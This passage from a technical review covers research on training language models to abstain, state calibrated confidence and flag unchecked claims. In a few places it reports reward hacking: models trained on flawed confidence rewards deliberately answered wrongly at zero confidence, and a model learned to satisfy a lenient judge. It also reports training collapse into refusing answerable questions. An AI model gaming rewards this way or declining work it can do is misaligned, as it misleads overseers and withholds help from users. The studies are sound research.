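| The same, with a second model to estimate confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
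| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR almost eliminated calibration error on HotpotQA with little loss of accuracy. When trained separately on math problems, it had a calibration error of 0.10 on math, compared with 0.26 for ordinary reinforcement learning. It was also the best calibrated of these methods on the new datasets, where ordinary reinforcement learning had made calibration worse than in the original model. But the average gap there between its stated confidence and its accuracy was 21 percentage points, which is too large for a developer to apply a 90% or 95% threshold directly to the stated confidence.

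### Problems with confidence rewards

RLCR's reward needs its correctness term because a model rewarded only for accurate confidence could give a deliberately wrong answer, state a confidence of 0 and get a perfect score. Tan, Lin and colleagues call this confidence reward hacking in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (2026).

The relative weight of the two terms also matters. If a model's best answer has a 30% chance of being right, giving it with an honest confidence of 0.3 earns 0.09 on average under RLCR. If a developer doubles the weight of the squared error, the same response earns −0.12, which is worse than the 0 the model would get for a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0. Tan and colleagues prove that RLCR's reward avoids this flaw, but that weighting the squared error more heavily or replacing it with the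 logarithmic score often used in forecasting introduces it. In their experiments, some models trained on flawed rewards did learn to answer selected questions wrongly.

They also connect confidence rewards to the penalty for wrong answers. If a model states its confidence before it learns the threshold, and its answer counts only when that confidence is above the threshold, then averaging the penalty rule's score over all thresholds gives a confidence reward. Different ways of weighting the thresholds give different rewards. RLCR's reward corresponds to giving each threshold t a weight of 2(1 − t), so the high thresholds that suit dangerous questions get very little weight. A model that states 99% confidence when its true chance of being right is 90% loses only 0.008 in expected reward. But at L = 20, if that overconfidence leads it to answer instead of declining, it loses 1.1 points on average.

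A developer who cares most about dangerous errors could penalize overconfidence more than underconfidence. Tan and colleagues designed rewards that do this, and models trained on them tended to state lower confidence than models trained on the other rewards.

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found that before the training begins, three open reasoning models stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses, including when they were wrong. Reinforcement learning can only reward responses the model produces, so a model that almost never says "30%" gets almost no chance to learn that saying it would sometimes earn a higher reward.

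When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, its calibration error fell, but its confidence became no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Its confidence mostly moved between a few high values. The model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of math problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. In Damani and colleagues' experiments, training with RLCR did improve this separation over the original model's. The results may differ because Damani and colleagues started from a model without earlier reasoning training.

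Wang and colleagues address this problem by fine-tuning the model on a wide range of confidence values before reinforcement learning. The model answers each question 50 times. The confidence target for each response is the average of the share of right answers and the response's own score, which is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If 60% of the answers are right, a right one gets a target of 0.8 and a wrong one 0.3. The training set contains equal numbers of responses for each target value. Wang and colleagues report that this improved both calibration and the ranking of answers with five reinforcement learning methods, without reducing accuracy much. Damani and colleagues had also tried a short fine-tuning stage before training on math, using analyses written by another model. It improved calibration but substantially reduced accuracy on new subjects.

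*Honesty over Accuracy* compares Reinforced Hesitation with RLCR on MATH by applying the threshold L/(1 + L) to the RLCR model's confidence. The two did about equally well at L = 0, and Reinforced Hesitation did better at every higher penalty. The largest gap was at L = 10, where Reinforced Hesitation scored 18.6 points more per 100 problems. It answered 66% of the problems and got 2.8% of all problems wrong, while the RLCR model answered 45% and got 2.6% wrong.

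Part of that gap comes from a poorly placed cutoff. The RLCR model answered 87% of the problems at thresholds of both 67% and 83% but only 45% at 91%, so many of its answers must have had a confidence between 83% and 91%. This fits Wang and colleagues' finding that stated confidence clusters at a few values. Keeping the 83% threshold at L = 10 would have closed about a third of the gap. The comparison also uses a separate Reinforced Hesitation model for each penalty but only one RLCR model, which can serve users with different needs without retraining.

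### TruthRL

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used the penalty rule with L fixed at 1. Its training method, GRPO, samples a group of answers to the same question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. Suppose a group contains only wrong answers and "I don't know". If both lose a point, as they do when every response except a right answer is penalized, the model has no reason to favor either. If abstaining scores 0 instead, "I don't know" scores above the average and becomes more likely. In a group that contains a right answer, abstaining tends to score below the average and becomes less likely. The same rule can therefore encourage abstention on some questions and discourage it on others, without anyone labeling which questions the model knows.

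Wei and colleagues trained their models on CRAG, a set of factual questions, with and without documents from a search. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Setting | Method | Right | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With documents | Before training | 48.8% | 7.7% | 43.5% |
| With documents | Reward for right answers only | 60.3% | 0.2% | 39.5% |
| With documents | TruthRL | 56.6% | 24.0% | 19.4% |
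| Without documents | Before training | 40.1% | 15.4% | 44.5% |
| Without documents | Reward for right answers only | 42.8% | 0% | 57.2% |
| Without documents | TruthRL | 38.7% | 45.0% | 16.3% |

When the model had documents, TruthRL raised accuracy and replaced many wrong answers with abstentions. Without documents, the model gave slightly fewer right answers, so the whole improvement came from abstaining. Rewarding only right answers gave the highest accuracy in both settings but nearly eliminated abstention.

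The training also reduced errors on three other sets of factual questions. On the grade-school math problems in GSM8K, wrong answers fell from 16.3% to 12.7% and right answers rose slightly. A copy of the model fine-tuned on "I don't know" examples declined to answer 91.3% of the same problems, so TruthRL transferred much better to math. Wei and colleagues also tried rewarding abstention on questions the original model could never answer. This lowered the overall score, probably because the labels for those questions became outdated as the model learned.

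### When training silences a model

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, show that a penalty for wrong answers can teach a model to decline questions it can easily answer. Let a be the probability that the model answers instead of abstaining, and let v be the internal score that determines it, with a = 1/(1 + e<sup>−v</sup>). Developers often add a second force to training that pulls the model back toward its original behavior. The combined push on v is

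a(1 − a) × [m − β(v − v<sub>0</sub>)],

where m = p − L(1 − p) is the expected score for answering, v<sub>0</sub> is the original value of v, and β is the strength of the pull.

If the model knows the answer, m is positive and training should make it more willing to answer. But the mechanism that sets v is partly shared across questions, so if answering every training question would lose points on average, training lowers v for all questions, including those the model knows. As a approaches zero, so does the factor a(1 − a), which multiplies both the reward and the pull toward the original model. At a = 0.5 the factor is 0.25, and at a = 0.001 it is about 0.001. The model then gets stuck because it rarely answers and so is rarely rewarded for being right. Meanwhile, its average reward rises from a negative number to zero, so the training curve would look like steady improvement to a developer.

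Che and colleagues produced this collapse in Qwen2.5-1.5B. They tracked 500 questions that the model could answer reliably and had not been trained on. Within ten training steps, the model's median probability of answering them fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less. When the researchers forced it to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time. In a comparison run, they removed only the reward signal from the hard questions, and the median probability stayed at 1.000. A 7-billion-parameter model collapsed just as quickly but began answering again after more than 6,000 steps.

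The collapse doesn't always happen, even when answering everything would lose points. On MATH, the copy trained without a penalty would score about −0.26 per problem at L = 10, yet Reinforced Hesitation's copy trained at L = 10 still answered two-thirds of the problems. Che and colleagues made the model choose between answering and declining with its first word, while Reinforced Hesitation let it reason first, which may have made the decision depend more on the question. In Reinforced Hesitation's logic puzzle experiments, abstention on the easy puzzles briefly rose to 97% and then fell to 10%, which looks like a collapse followed by recovery. The medical model that declined more than 99% of questions may have collapsed and not recovered, but its low accuracy explains the result equally well.

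GRPO can also cancel out the size of the penalty because, after subtracting the group's average reward, it divides by the spread of rewards within the group. Suppose a group of eight replies contains seven abstentions and one wrong answer. Raising the penalty from 1 to 20 makes both the wrong answer's distance from the average and the spread 20 times as large, so the result after division is the same. Che and colleagues show that once answers become this rare, the model trains as if L were 1, whatever penalty the developer chose. This doesn't affect TruthRL, where L is already 1, or Reinforced Hesitation, which used a version of GRPO without the division.

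A similar effect may explain why some models have almost the same coverage under different rewards for abstaining. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, trained TruthRL models with several such rewards. When abstentions and wrong answers both received −1, the models answered nearly everything. Raising the reward for abstaining to −0.9 made coverage drop sharply, but further increases made little difference. Across rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5, coverage differed by less than 5 percentage points in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset. In a group that contains only wrong answers and abstentions, the size of the gap between their rewards has no effect once the rewards are divided by their spread.

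Wei and colleagues got a wider range of abstention rates from the same three rewards. Their models abstained on 15.4%, 24.0% and 33.7% of CRAG questions. Even so, a developer can't rely on adjusting the reward to reach a chosen level of coverage.

Che and colleagues recommend keeping abstention out of training. The model always answers, each answer gets a confidence estimate, and the developer applies a threshold to it afterwards. Their reward resembles RLCR's but gives twice as much weight to correctness. With this reward, the small model's coverage rose from 47% to about 80% and its accuracy from 43% to 69%. They used a probe to read confidence from the model's activations, so they did not test confidence stated in words.

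### Better answers or better abstention

Zhang and colleagues question whether training a model to abstain teaches it much about when to abstain. A trained model can make fewer errors than the original at the same coverage by answering more questions correctly, or by choosing better which questions to decline. They separate these two effects with the formula

risk = r<sub>0</sub>/c − G<sub>ans</sub> − [(1 − c)/c] × G<sub>dis</sub>.

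Here r<sub>0</sub> is the original model's error rate when it answers everything, and c is the coverage. *Answering ability*, G<sub>ans</sub>, is the number of answers that training corrected minus the number it made wrong, divided by the number of questions answered. *Distinguishing ability*, G<sub>dis</sub>, is the share of declined questions that the original model would have gotten wrong.

For example, suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong, and a method makes it decline 50 of them. If 35 of those 50 would have been wrong, G<sub>dis</sub> is 0.7 and five errors remain among the 50 answers, a risk of 10%. If training also corrects two of those five errors and makes no correct answers wrong, G<sub>ans</sub> is 0.04 and the risk falls to 6%.

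Zhang and colleagues applied this to three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and three sets of factual questions, without search. To compare TruthRL with the original models, they had the original models answer every question, then withheld the least confident answers until coverage matched TruthRL's. The next table shows the averages.

| Method | Declined questions that the original model would have gotten wrong | Answering ability |
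|---|---|---|
| Original model, average token probability | 59.5% | 0 |
| Original model, P(True) | 74.8% | 0 |
| Original model, semantic entropy | 84.6% | 0 |
| TruthRL | 84.3% | 5.1 points |

Semantic entropy identified errors as well as TruthRL did. A comparison with a weaker confidence signal would have suggested that TruthRL had learned a special skill at abstaining. TruthRL's remaining advantage was that it answered more questions correctly, which ordinary reinforcement learning can also achieve.

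Zhang and colleagues therefore trained the models only for accuracy, then used a probe to decide which answers to withhold. At the same coverage, this method's average risk was 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's and 8.1 points lower than R-Tuning's. It beat TruthRL in 17 of 27 comparisons. The developer could also adjust the probe's threshold afterwards to get any level of coverage, while each TruthRL model had only one level.

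The average advantage over TruthRL came from Qwen3-8B, the only reasoning model of the three, where the risk was 5.05 points lower. On the other two models, the risk was 0.3 points higher on average. With semantic entropy instead of a probe, the overall advantage shrank to only 0.17 points. Accuracy training often made the models' own confidence signals worse, especially in Llama, so the researchers had to train a new probe afterwards. Training a probe requires questions with known answers, and Moon's results suggest that a threshold set on one kind of question may not suit another.

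Zhang and colleagues say their results are not evidence against abstention training, and they offer their method as a baseline that such training should beat. In one of their tests, adding a probe to TruthRL sometimes gave lower risk than their method when coverage was low. High-stakes questions call for that level of caution, so learned abstention may still help there. All the tests used short factual questions with known answers. At TruthRL's usual coverage, about a quarter of the answers were wrong with either method.

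### Claims that nobody can grade

All these methods depend on knowing whether an answer is right. Developers can still train a model on some claims it can't check. For example, a developer who knows last year's registration deadlines can ask the model about them with search switched off and grade its answers. But if a deadline changes after the developer collects the reference answers, training then penalizes correct answers. Developers also can't grade a claim about what a stranger's medical file says. Long answers are hard to grade too, because the grader has to judge each claim separately and decide how much each error matters.

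Abstain-R1, a 2026 method described in *Honesty over Accuracy*, rewards a model for declining a question that lacks necessary information and for correctly stating what is missing. This would apply when a parent asks about a dose without giving the child's weight. The training still needs questions for which somebody has already identified what is missing.

Another option is to have a second model judge the claims, but then the first model learns to predict the judge's verdict. Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right, and the judge accepts every right answer and half of all wrong ones because they sound plausible. The judge will accept the answer 65% of the time, so the model maximizes its expected reward under RLCR by stating 65% confidence. The training would make the model overconfident about the errors that are hardest to notice.

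Judge models make mistakes even when they are given the right answer. Zhang and colleagues compared five judge models with human graders on 300 replies. The judge they chose accepted one reply that the graders had not marked as correct, while the other four, including GPT 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, each accepted between 8 and 21. Without a reference answer, a judge has to rely on its memory, which may contain the same misconceptions as the model it is judging.

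Grading can also discourage warnings. Zhang and colleagues instruct their judge to count a wrong answer as wrong even if it includes "I think" or "I'm not sure", and not to allow hedging in right answers. Such grading does not reward a model for writing, "I think it closes on October 5, but I haven't checked". But if the grader rewards the warning itself, a model can earn that reward by attaching a warning to everything. To reward only useful warnings, the grader must identify which claims were doubtful and which errors would have mattered.

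Developers can grade some claims by waiting. For example, someone can find out tomorrow whether the shop was open tonight. For claims that remain impossible to grade, developers have to train on ones they can grade and rely on the habit carrying over.

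## Saying which claims need checking

A model that has reason to doubt a claim still has to tell the reader. It can use an *epistemic marker*, a word or phrase that shows how sure the speaker is, as in "Registration probably closes on October 5." It can give a number, such as "70% sure". Or it can add a verification flag, such as "I have not checked this date, so confirm it with the county clerk."

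Confidence markers and numbers are only as accurate as the model's knowledge of its own limits. A model can correctly flag that it has not checked a claim even when its confidence is badly off, because the flag describes what the model has done. For example, a model that has learned last year's date too well may be 99% sure of it, but it can still truthfully write that it has not looked the date up. The flag also shows the reader where to check.

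People interpret uncertainty markers very differently. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, a survey by Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025), reports that people use "possible" for probabilities from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. Stakes also affect how people read the word. People took "possible" to mean a higher probability when it referred to deafness than when it referred to insomnia, although the two conditions were equally common.

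The meaning of markers also varies between languages. In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) asked speakers of seven languages how confident a chatbot seemed in answers with different hedges. The average reader gave each answer a confidence range more than 20 percentage points wide. Italian and Hindi speakers read the weakest hedges as more confident than others did, and Japanese speakers read the strongest expressions as less confident. Some of the difference may come from the phrases, which were different in each language, and each language had only seven to ten readers.

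Numbers are clearer, but they can seem more exact than they are. Ulmer and colleagues note that listeners usually treat round numbers as approximate and a figure such as 52% as precise. A model's percentages may also have little basis. On multiple-choice questions, Terranova and colleagues found that stated percentages were the worst calibrated of four confidence signals, behind token probabilities, agreement between repeated answers and the wording of hedges.

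### One answer with three kinds of warning

Suppose a parent asks about giving acetaminophen to a child with a fever, and a model answers from memory with four claims: "Acetaminophen lowers a fever. The right dose depends on the child's weight. Some cold medicines also contain it. The children's liquid has 160 mg in each 5 ml."

Any pharmacist would confirm the claims about fever, weight and cold medicines. The strength is right for the standard American product, but pharmacies in other countries sell other strengths, and the model can't check the bottle. A parent who measures a stronger liquid by volume will give too much. The table shows three ways to add a warning.

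| Warning | Answer |
|---|---|
| Blanket disclaimer | "I am not a doctor, and this information may be wrong. Acetaminophen lowers a fever. The right dose depends on the child's weight. Some cold medicines also contain it. The children's liquid has 160 mg in each 5 ml." |
| Marker on every claim | "Acetaminophen probably lowers a fever. I think the right dose depends on the child's weight. Some cold medicines may also contain it. The children's liquid likely has 160 mg in each 5 ml." |
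| One flag | "Acetaminophen lowers a fever. The right dose depends on the child's weight. Some cold medicines also contain it. The children's liquid often has 160 mg in each 5 ml, but I can't see your bottle. Check the strength on the label before you measure a dose, or ask a pharmacist." |

The disclaimer, a kind now rare in medical answers, applies equally to all four claims, so it doesn't help the parent find the doubtful one. The markers make well-established facts sound doubtful, and "may also contain it" could lead a parent to ignore the risk of giving the same drug twice. The flag marks only the doubtful claim for checking, which takes a few seconds.

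The decision rule gives the same result. A reliable check is worthwhile when (1 − p)(1 + L) is greater than the penalty for checking. Suppose L is 20 for all three claims, and the model's confidence p is 99% for the claims about the weight and the cold medicines but only 85% for the claim about the strength. A check is then worth 0.21 for each of the first two and 3.15 for the strength. If the penalty is 0.3, only the strength is worth checking.

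### How often wrong answers carry a hedge

Models usually don't hedge their wrong answers. In *Wrong with Confidence* (November 2026), Sadi, Tasin and colleagues asked five open-weight models 142 factual questions without prompting them to express confidence. The models gave 75.3% of their wrong answers without a hedge such as "I think" or "might". The share ranged from 60.8% for Gemma 4 31B to 82.5% for Nemotron 3 Super.

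Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%, but hedging distinguished wrong answers from right ones only slightly better than chance (AUROC 0.56, where 0.5 is chance). By the study's figures, discarding every hedged answer would remove about 17% of the answers and reduce the error rate only from 44% to 40%.

Sadi and colleagues also asked each question with the key name removed. A question about which tribe Geronimo led became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for the missing information about a third of the time and otherwise guessed. Their error rate rose from 39.1% to 52.0%. The share of wrong answers that they hedged also rose, from 22.3% to 27.3%, but that difference could be due to chance. Only 5.7% of the answers pointed out that something was missing or stated what the model had assumed.

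The study probably understates how much models can hedge, because the prompt asked for concise answers and the raters counted "likely" as unhedged. The two raters agreed only moderately about hedging at first, so they reread the definitions and scored the answers again.

### Whether a marker keeps its meaning

A model could use markers in its own way and still be informative. If its "fairly certain" answers were consistently right 60% of the time, a developer could learn this and translate the phrase for users. Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025) tested this with seven models and seven datasets in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*. They measured how often a model's answers with each marker were right, then checked whether the figure held for new questions.

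On new questions from the same dataset, the markers had an average calibration error of 8.2 percentage points. For every model except GPT-4o, this error was lower than for percentages that the model stated directly. On questions from other datasets, the markers' average error was 17.7 points, slightly worse than the 16.6 points for stated percentages.

Answers with the same marker tended to be right more often on datasets where the model did better overall, so an answer marked "fairly certain" tends to be less reliable on a hard exam than on an easy one. The order of the markers also varied, with an average correlation of only 0.21 between the rankings on different datasets. Liu and colleagues found that more accurate models used markers more consistently.

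A model might use uncertainty markers consistently to express its own confidence even if that confidence is a poor guide to the truth. In May 2026, Liu and Cohan tested this weaker requirement on 13 models and 11 datasets in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* They estimated a model's confidence in a sentence by having it answer the same question several more times and counting how many of the new answers contradicted the sentence. They then averaged these estimates across all sentences with a given marker to get that marker's internal confidence.

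When the 13 models used a marker in a new sentence, their internal confidence differed from their usual confidence for that marker by an average of 12 percentage points within a dataset and 20 points across datasets. Different markers also had similar confidence values, so the models had few clearly distinct levels of doubt.

Most models seemed to rank their markers consistently, but Liu and Cohan had counted the absence of a hedge as a marker. When they excluded it, the correlation between rankings fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, although it hardly changed for the small Qwen3-1.7B. Much of the apparent consistency came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. A reader may therefore learn something from whether a model hedges, but can't rely on the difference between "probably" and "possibly".

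### Training the wording

Research on training models to state their confidence began with numbers and simple labels. In 2022, Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans fine-tuned GPT-3 to state its confidence after each answer to an arithmetic problem, as either a percentage or a word such as "medium". They based the target confidence on the model's accuracy on problems of the same type. Ulmer and colleagues found 53 relevant papers from 2022 onward, most of which relied on prompting and numerical confidence. RLCR, the reinforcement learning method with a confidence reward, also trains models to state a number.

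LACIE, a 2024 method by Elias Stengel-Eskin, Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal, trains a model's wording using a second model as a listener, which accepts or rejects each answer based on how confident it sounds. Training favors right answers that the listener accepts and wrong answers that it rejects, so the model learns to sound sure only when it is likely to be right. In a test, human readers accepted 47% fewer wrong answers after this training and about as many right ones.

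A newer method changes the wording after the model has answered, without training the model. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, call it RALC. It has four steps:

1. The model answers the question 20 times, and the software groups the answers by meaning. It keeps an answer from the largest group and estimates confidence, for example from the share of answers in that group.
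2. A correction fitted to questions with known answers adjusts this confidence to match how often such answers are right.
3. The software searches a list of hedging phrases for the five closest to the corrected confidence. Three small language models have already rated how sure each phrase sounds.
4. Another model rewrites the answer using those phrases as a guide.

Suppose 12 of 20 answers give October 5 as the date registration closes. The raw confidence is 60%, but the correction may show that such answers are right only 45% of the time. RALC would then look for phrases that readers take to mean about 45% and rewrite the answer as "It may close on October 5."

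RALC represents each confidence as a distribution because readers disagree about what a phrase means. It describes a distribution by its average and by how closely readers agree, and looks for phrases that match on both. One of its measures of error gives the largest penalty when readers agree that an answer sounds sure but the answer is wrong.

Yeh and colleagues tested RALC on five open models and three question datasets. Using agreement between answers as the signal, RALC reduced the calibration error of the wording by 45% to 59% on average, depending on the dataset. When they fitted the correction on one dataset and used it on another, the error fell by 30% to 62%. RALC also did better than telling the model to hedge.

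Language models judged how confident the rewritten answers sounded, so the results do not show how people would respond, although Yeh and colleagues checked these judges against a set of human ratings. RALC also can't correct a confidence signal that misses an error. For example, agreement between answers misses a mistake that the model keeps repeating.

*ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a method for training models to describe images, discourages them from hedging everything to avoid penalties. It allows one hedge for every 90 words and multiplies the reward by about 0.905 for each extra one, so five extra hedges reduce the reward to 61% of its original value. However, the reduction depends only on the number of hedges, not on whether they are in the right place. In the acetaminophen answer, a hedge on the fever claim would reduce the reward as much as one on the strength.

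### Splitting a long answer into claims

RALC gives one confidence score to a whole answer. Methods for long answers instead split the text into claims, decide which are checkable and worth checking, and score each claim. The software can then flag or remove the doubtful claims.

Splitting requires some care, because a claim can change meaning outside its sentence. "The liquid has 160 mg in each 5 ml" is true of one product and false of another, so the extracted claim has to name the product. An extracted claim also has to make clear anything it refers to in an earlier sentence.

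*DEER* (Han, Kim et al., 2026), a test for AI systems that write research reports, sorts claims into six types. Type A claims have their own citation. Types B and C have none, but depend on a source cited earlier in the same paragraph or in a previous one. Types D to F include statements about the report's structure and claims with no source that the checker can find.

In an example from Han and colleagues, a report states, with a citation, that certain solar cells have reached efficiencies above 45%. The next sentence attributes the increase to layers of different materials but has no citation. A model finds the earlier sentence that this claim depends on and checks the claim against that sentence's source. The report later states that the panels can withstand a Category 4 hurricane, and the checker finds no source for that claim.

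DEER does not check the hurricane claim because the report contains nothing to check it against. That suits a test of how well a report uses its sources, but the claim would be a strong candidate for a verification flag. A chatbot without search produces mostly claims of this kind, so software that uses DEER's claim types would need to treat a missing source as a reason to flag a claim.

*RAVE* (Li and Zubiaga, 2025) defines a checkable claim as one that contains at least one factual statement, true or false, that outside evidence could settle. A politician's promise to introduce mask mandates is not checkable because it describes an intention. RAVE searches the web for the people, places and events in a claim, then scores each result for relevance and for the reliability of its source. GPT-4o then uses the three best results and their scores to classify the claim as checkable or not.

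The scoring improved accuracy only slightly. On tweets about COVID-19, RAVE was right 83.3% of the time, compared with 82.9% using the top search results and 82.1% using no search. On sentences from political debates, it recognized only 53% of the checkable claims, and most of those it missed lacked details such as names and dates. Chatbots' answers often contain exact names and figures, which may make them easier to sort, but Li and Zubiaga did not test RAVE on any.

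Not every checkable claim is worth checking. Li and Zubiaga note that most earlier systems chose claims for journalists to check based on how important or interesting they were to the public. For a chatbot, a claim's importance to the person asking matters more. For example, a parent about to give a child medicine should check the strength of that bottle, even though few newspapers would investigate it.

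### Giving each sentence a score

Asking a model many questions about every claim is slow, so Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LoVeC*, train a model to write a confidence from 0 to 10 after each sentence as it answers. A fact-checking model with relevant web pages rates how accurate each sentence is. If f is this rating and c is the stated confidence, both on a scale from 0 to 1, the main part of the reward is the average over all sentences of

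f log c + (1 − f) log(1 − c).

This is highest when c equals f. For a false sentence, a confidence of 0.9 is penalized about 22 times as heavily as a confidence of 0.1. LoVeC also has a DPO version, which pairs each answer with a copy that has the same text but random wrong scores, and trains the model to prefer the accurate scores.

The table compares the reinforcement learning version with LUQ, an earlier method that measures agreement between repeated long answers. Both methods used Llama 3 8B to score sentences in existing text. The squared error measures the difference between confidence and accuracy. The rank correlation measures how closely the ranking of sentences by confidence matched their ranking by accuracy.

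| Subjects | Squared error: LUQ | Squared error: LoVeC | Rank correlation: LUQ | Rank correlation: LoVeC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topics from real chats, the source of the training data | 0.145 | 0.057 | 0.568 | 0.570 |
| People | 0.200 | 0.085 | 0.638 | 0.647 |
| People, cities, films and companies | 0.167 | 0.113 | 0.625 | 0.628 |

LoVeC's numbers were much closer than LUQ's to the sentences' accuracy, but it was hardly better at ranking the sentences. Recalibrating LUQ might therefore provide much of the same advantage. LoVeC was also about 20 times faster, because it needs only one answer. Combining the two methods raised the rank correlation by about 0.05, so each detects some doubtful sentences that the other misses.

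Zhang and colleagues found no sign that the model had gamed the confidence reward, since its answers stayed about as long and as accurate as before. But the method scores whole sentences, not individual claims, so a sentence with a correct drug name and a wrong dose gets a single score.

Readers would not want a number after every sentence or a marker on every claim. Because the scores have a fixed format, software can hide them and show a flag only when a score is below a threshold. The threshold could be higher when the stakes are higher, so that the software flags a score of 8 for a drug dose but not for a film's release date.

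### Unsupported claims are often true

A system with search tools keeps a record of the pages it has read and the calculations it has run. Software can compare each claim in the answer with this record and flag any that the record doesn't support. A claim the record supports is called grounded.

*AgenticFinBench* (2026) shows why grounding is different from truth. It gives 230 real financial questions to 18 combinations of a model and the software that runs it. An auditing model first checks whether each claim in an answer is supported by the record, then whether the claim is true, searching for more evidence if needed. Financial experts agreed with about 92% of its judgments at each step.

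Between 43% and 91% of the ungrounded claims proved true. For some of the others, the auditor found no evidence either way. Models can state many facts correctly without looking them up, so treating every ungrounded claim as an error would produce many false alarms. Grounded claims can also be false, because a system may accurately repeat a mistake from a source.

The flag "I have not checked this" is accurate for every ungrounded claim, but "this may be wrong" would cast doubt on many true ones. Even accurate flags could become too frequent. Nearly 15% of GPT-6 Astra's claims were ungrounded but true, so flagging every ungrounded claim in a 40-claim answer would put about six flags on true statements. Flagging would therefore also need to depend on confidence and stakes.

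But even a low rate of false claims can affect many answers, which matters to someone who acts on a whole report. Depending on the system, claims that were both ungrounded and contradicted by evidence made up only 0.03% to 2.38% of all claims, but 0.9% to 47.0% of answers contained at least one.

Search results don't prevent all these errors. In one case, Kimi K3 retrieved prices showing that shares in the toy company Pop Mart had fallen about 17% since the start of the year, then reported a rise of 16.6%. It would have been false to flag the claim as made without a search, and only comparing the claim with the retrieved prices could reveal the error.

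### What readers do with warnings

A flag helps only if readers act on it. In the earlier example with an L of 20, a flagged answer was better than declining only if at least 61% of readers checked it. Real conversations give some idea of how people respond to flags, but they can't directly show what share of readers check.

In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) analyzed 489,283 chatbot answers, each paired with the user's next message. In about three-quarters of the pairs, the user responded to a checkable claim or recommendation. In 28.7% of these, the user asked for evidence or confirmation, or disputed the answer. The logs don't show whether users looked anything up elsewhere, and a user who asks the same chatbot "Are you sure?" has not verified the claim.

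The chatbots rarely made checking easy. They referred to research, reports, experts or other authorities in 31.9% of these answers but included a web address in only 1.33%. The software that detected such references was right about two-thirds of the time in a small test, but after adjusting for this, there were still about 16 references for every web address. A reader who is told only "according to the agency's official notice" still has to find the notice to check the claim.

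The table below shows how the user's next message differed when an answer contained a warning. Each figure is the change in the likelihood that the user checked or disputed the answer, relative to the likelihood that they accepted it.

| What the answer contained | Asking for evidence or confirmation | Disputing the answer |
|---|---|---|
| A hedge or other sign of uncertainty | +10% | +4% |
| A suggestion to check | +23% | +24% |
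| A refusal | +83% | +109% |

These are associations, so the warnings may not have caused the differences. For example, chatbots may hedge more on difficult questions, where users would have questioned the answers anyway. The differences also seemed to depend on the task. In conversations about technical problems, users were 8% more likely to ask for support after a hedge but 14% less likely to dispute the answer.

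Conversations varied widely around the average. In the most skeptical tenth of conversations with at least five relevant answers, users questioned 70% or more of those answers. A flag might therefore reach enough careful readers to look useful on average while doing little for people who rarely check.

*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a controlled experiment from 2024 by Kim and colleagues, in which phrases such as "I'm not sure" made people less confident in an AI system's answers and less likely to accept them. But to be useful, a warning has to reduce reliance on wrong answers more than on right ones.

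People may also become only slightly less sure of their own decisions when a system is less certain. In an experiment reported in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people rated their confidence in their decisions at about 5.9 out of 7 when the AI's certainty was high and 5.6 when it was low. Explaining the uncertainty did not change their confidence.

### When AI advice replaces "I don't know"

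A confident wrong answer can also stop readers from recognizing the limits of their own knowledge. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, July 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 participants. The researchers asked everyone six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of a team's uniform, and let them decline to answer any of them. Some participants also had access to advice from an AI model, and the researchers had chosen the questions to mislead that model. The table shows how often people declined.

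| Experiment | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1a: live AI advice on request | 36% | 6% |
| 1b: recorded AI advice on request | 44% | 3% |
| 2: no money at stake | 17% | 1% |
| 2: money at stake | 21% | 2% |
| 3: no money at stake | 32% | 2% |
| 3: money at stake, with a reminder on each question | 41% | 8% |
| 4: advice shown automatically, no money at stake | 35% | 1% |
| 4: advice shown automatically, money at stake | 39% | 7% |

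Where money was at stake, participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. These payoffs set L to 1 in the decision rule, so participants should have answered only when they were more than 50% sure. In the second experiment, people with money at stake and access to AI answered only 17% of the questions correctly but declined 2%. On average, they would have lost about 38 cents over the six questions, compared with about 8 cents for people without AI.

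The advice also made people much more confident. When no money was at stake, average confidence in the second experiment rose from 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale, and across the last three experiments, people without AI answered 27.5% of the questions correctly, while people with AI answered 9.2% correctly. Some people must therefore have accepted the AI's wrong answer over a right one they had or could have worked out.

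With money at stake, people were somewhat more careful. They asked for advice less often and gave more right answers when AI was available. But they still declined to answer far less often than without AI, even when a reminder of the penalty appeared beside each question. Larger sums, or a risk to someone's health, might have had a stronger effect.

The AI was almost always wrong, and the questions covered only films, so Marcoccia and colleagues could not show how people respond to advice that is usually right. They also did not test whether a warning such as "I have not checked this" would have made people more willing to say "I don't know". Until someone tests this, the experiments are a further reason for a model to leave out a dangerous detail it may have wrong, because readers may treat a suggested answer as knowledge once they have seen it.

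## Tests on subjects absent from training

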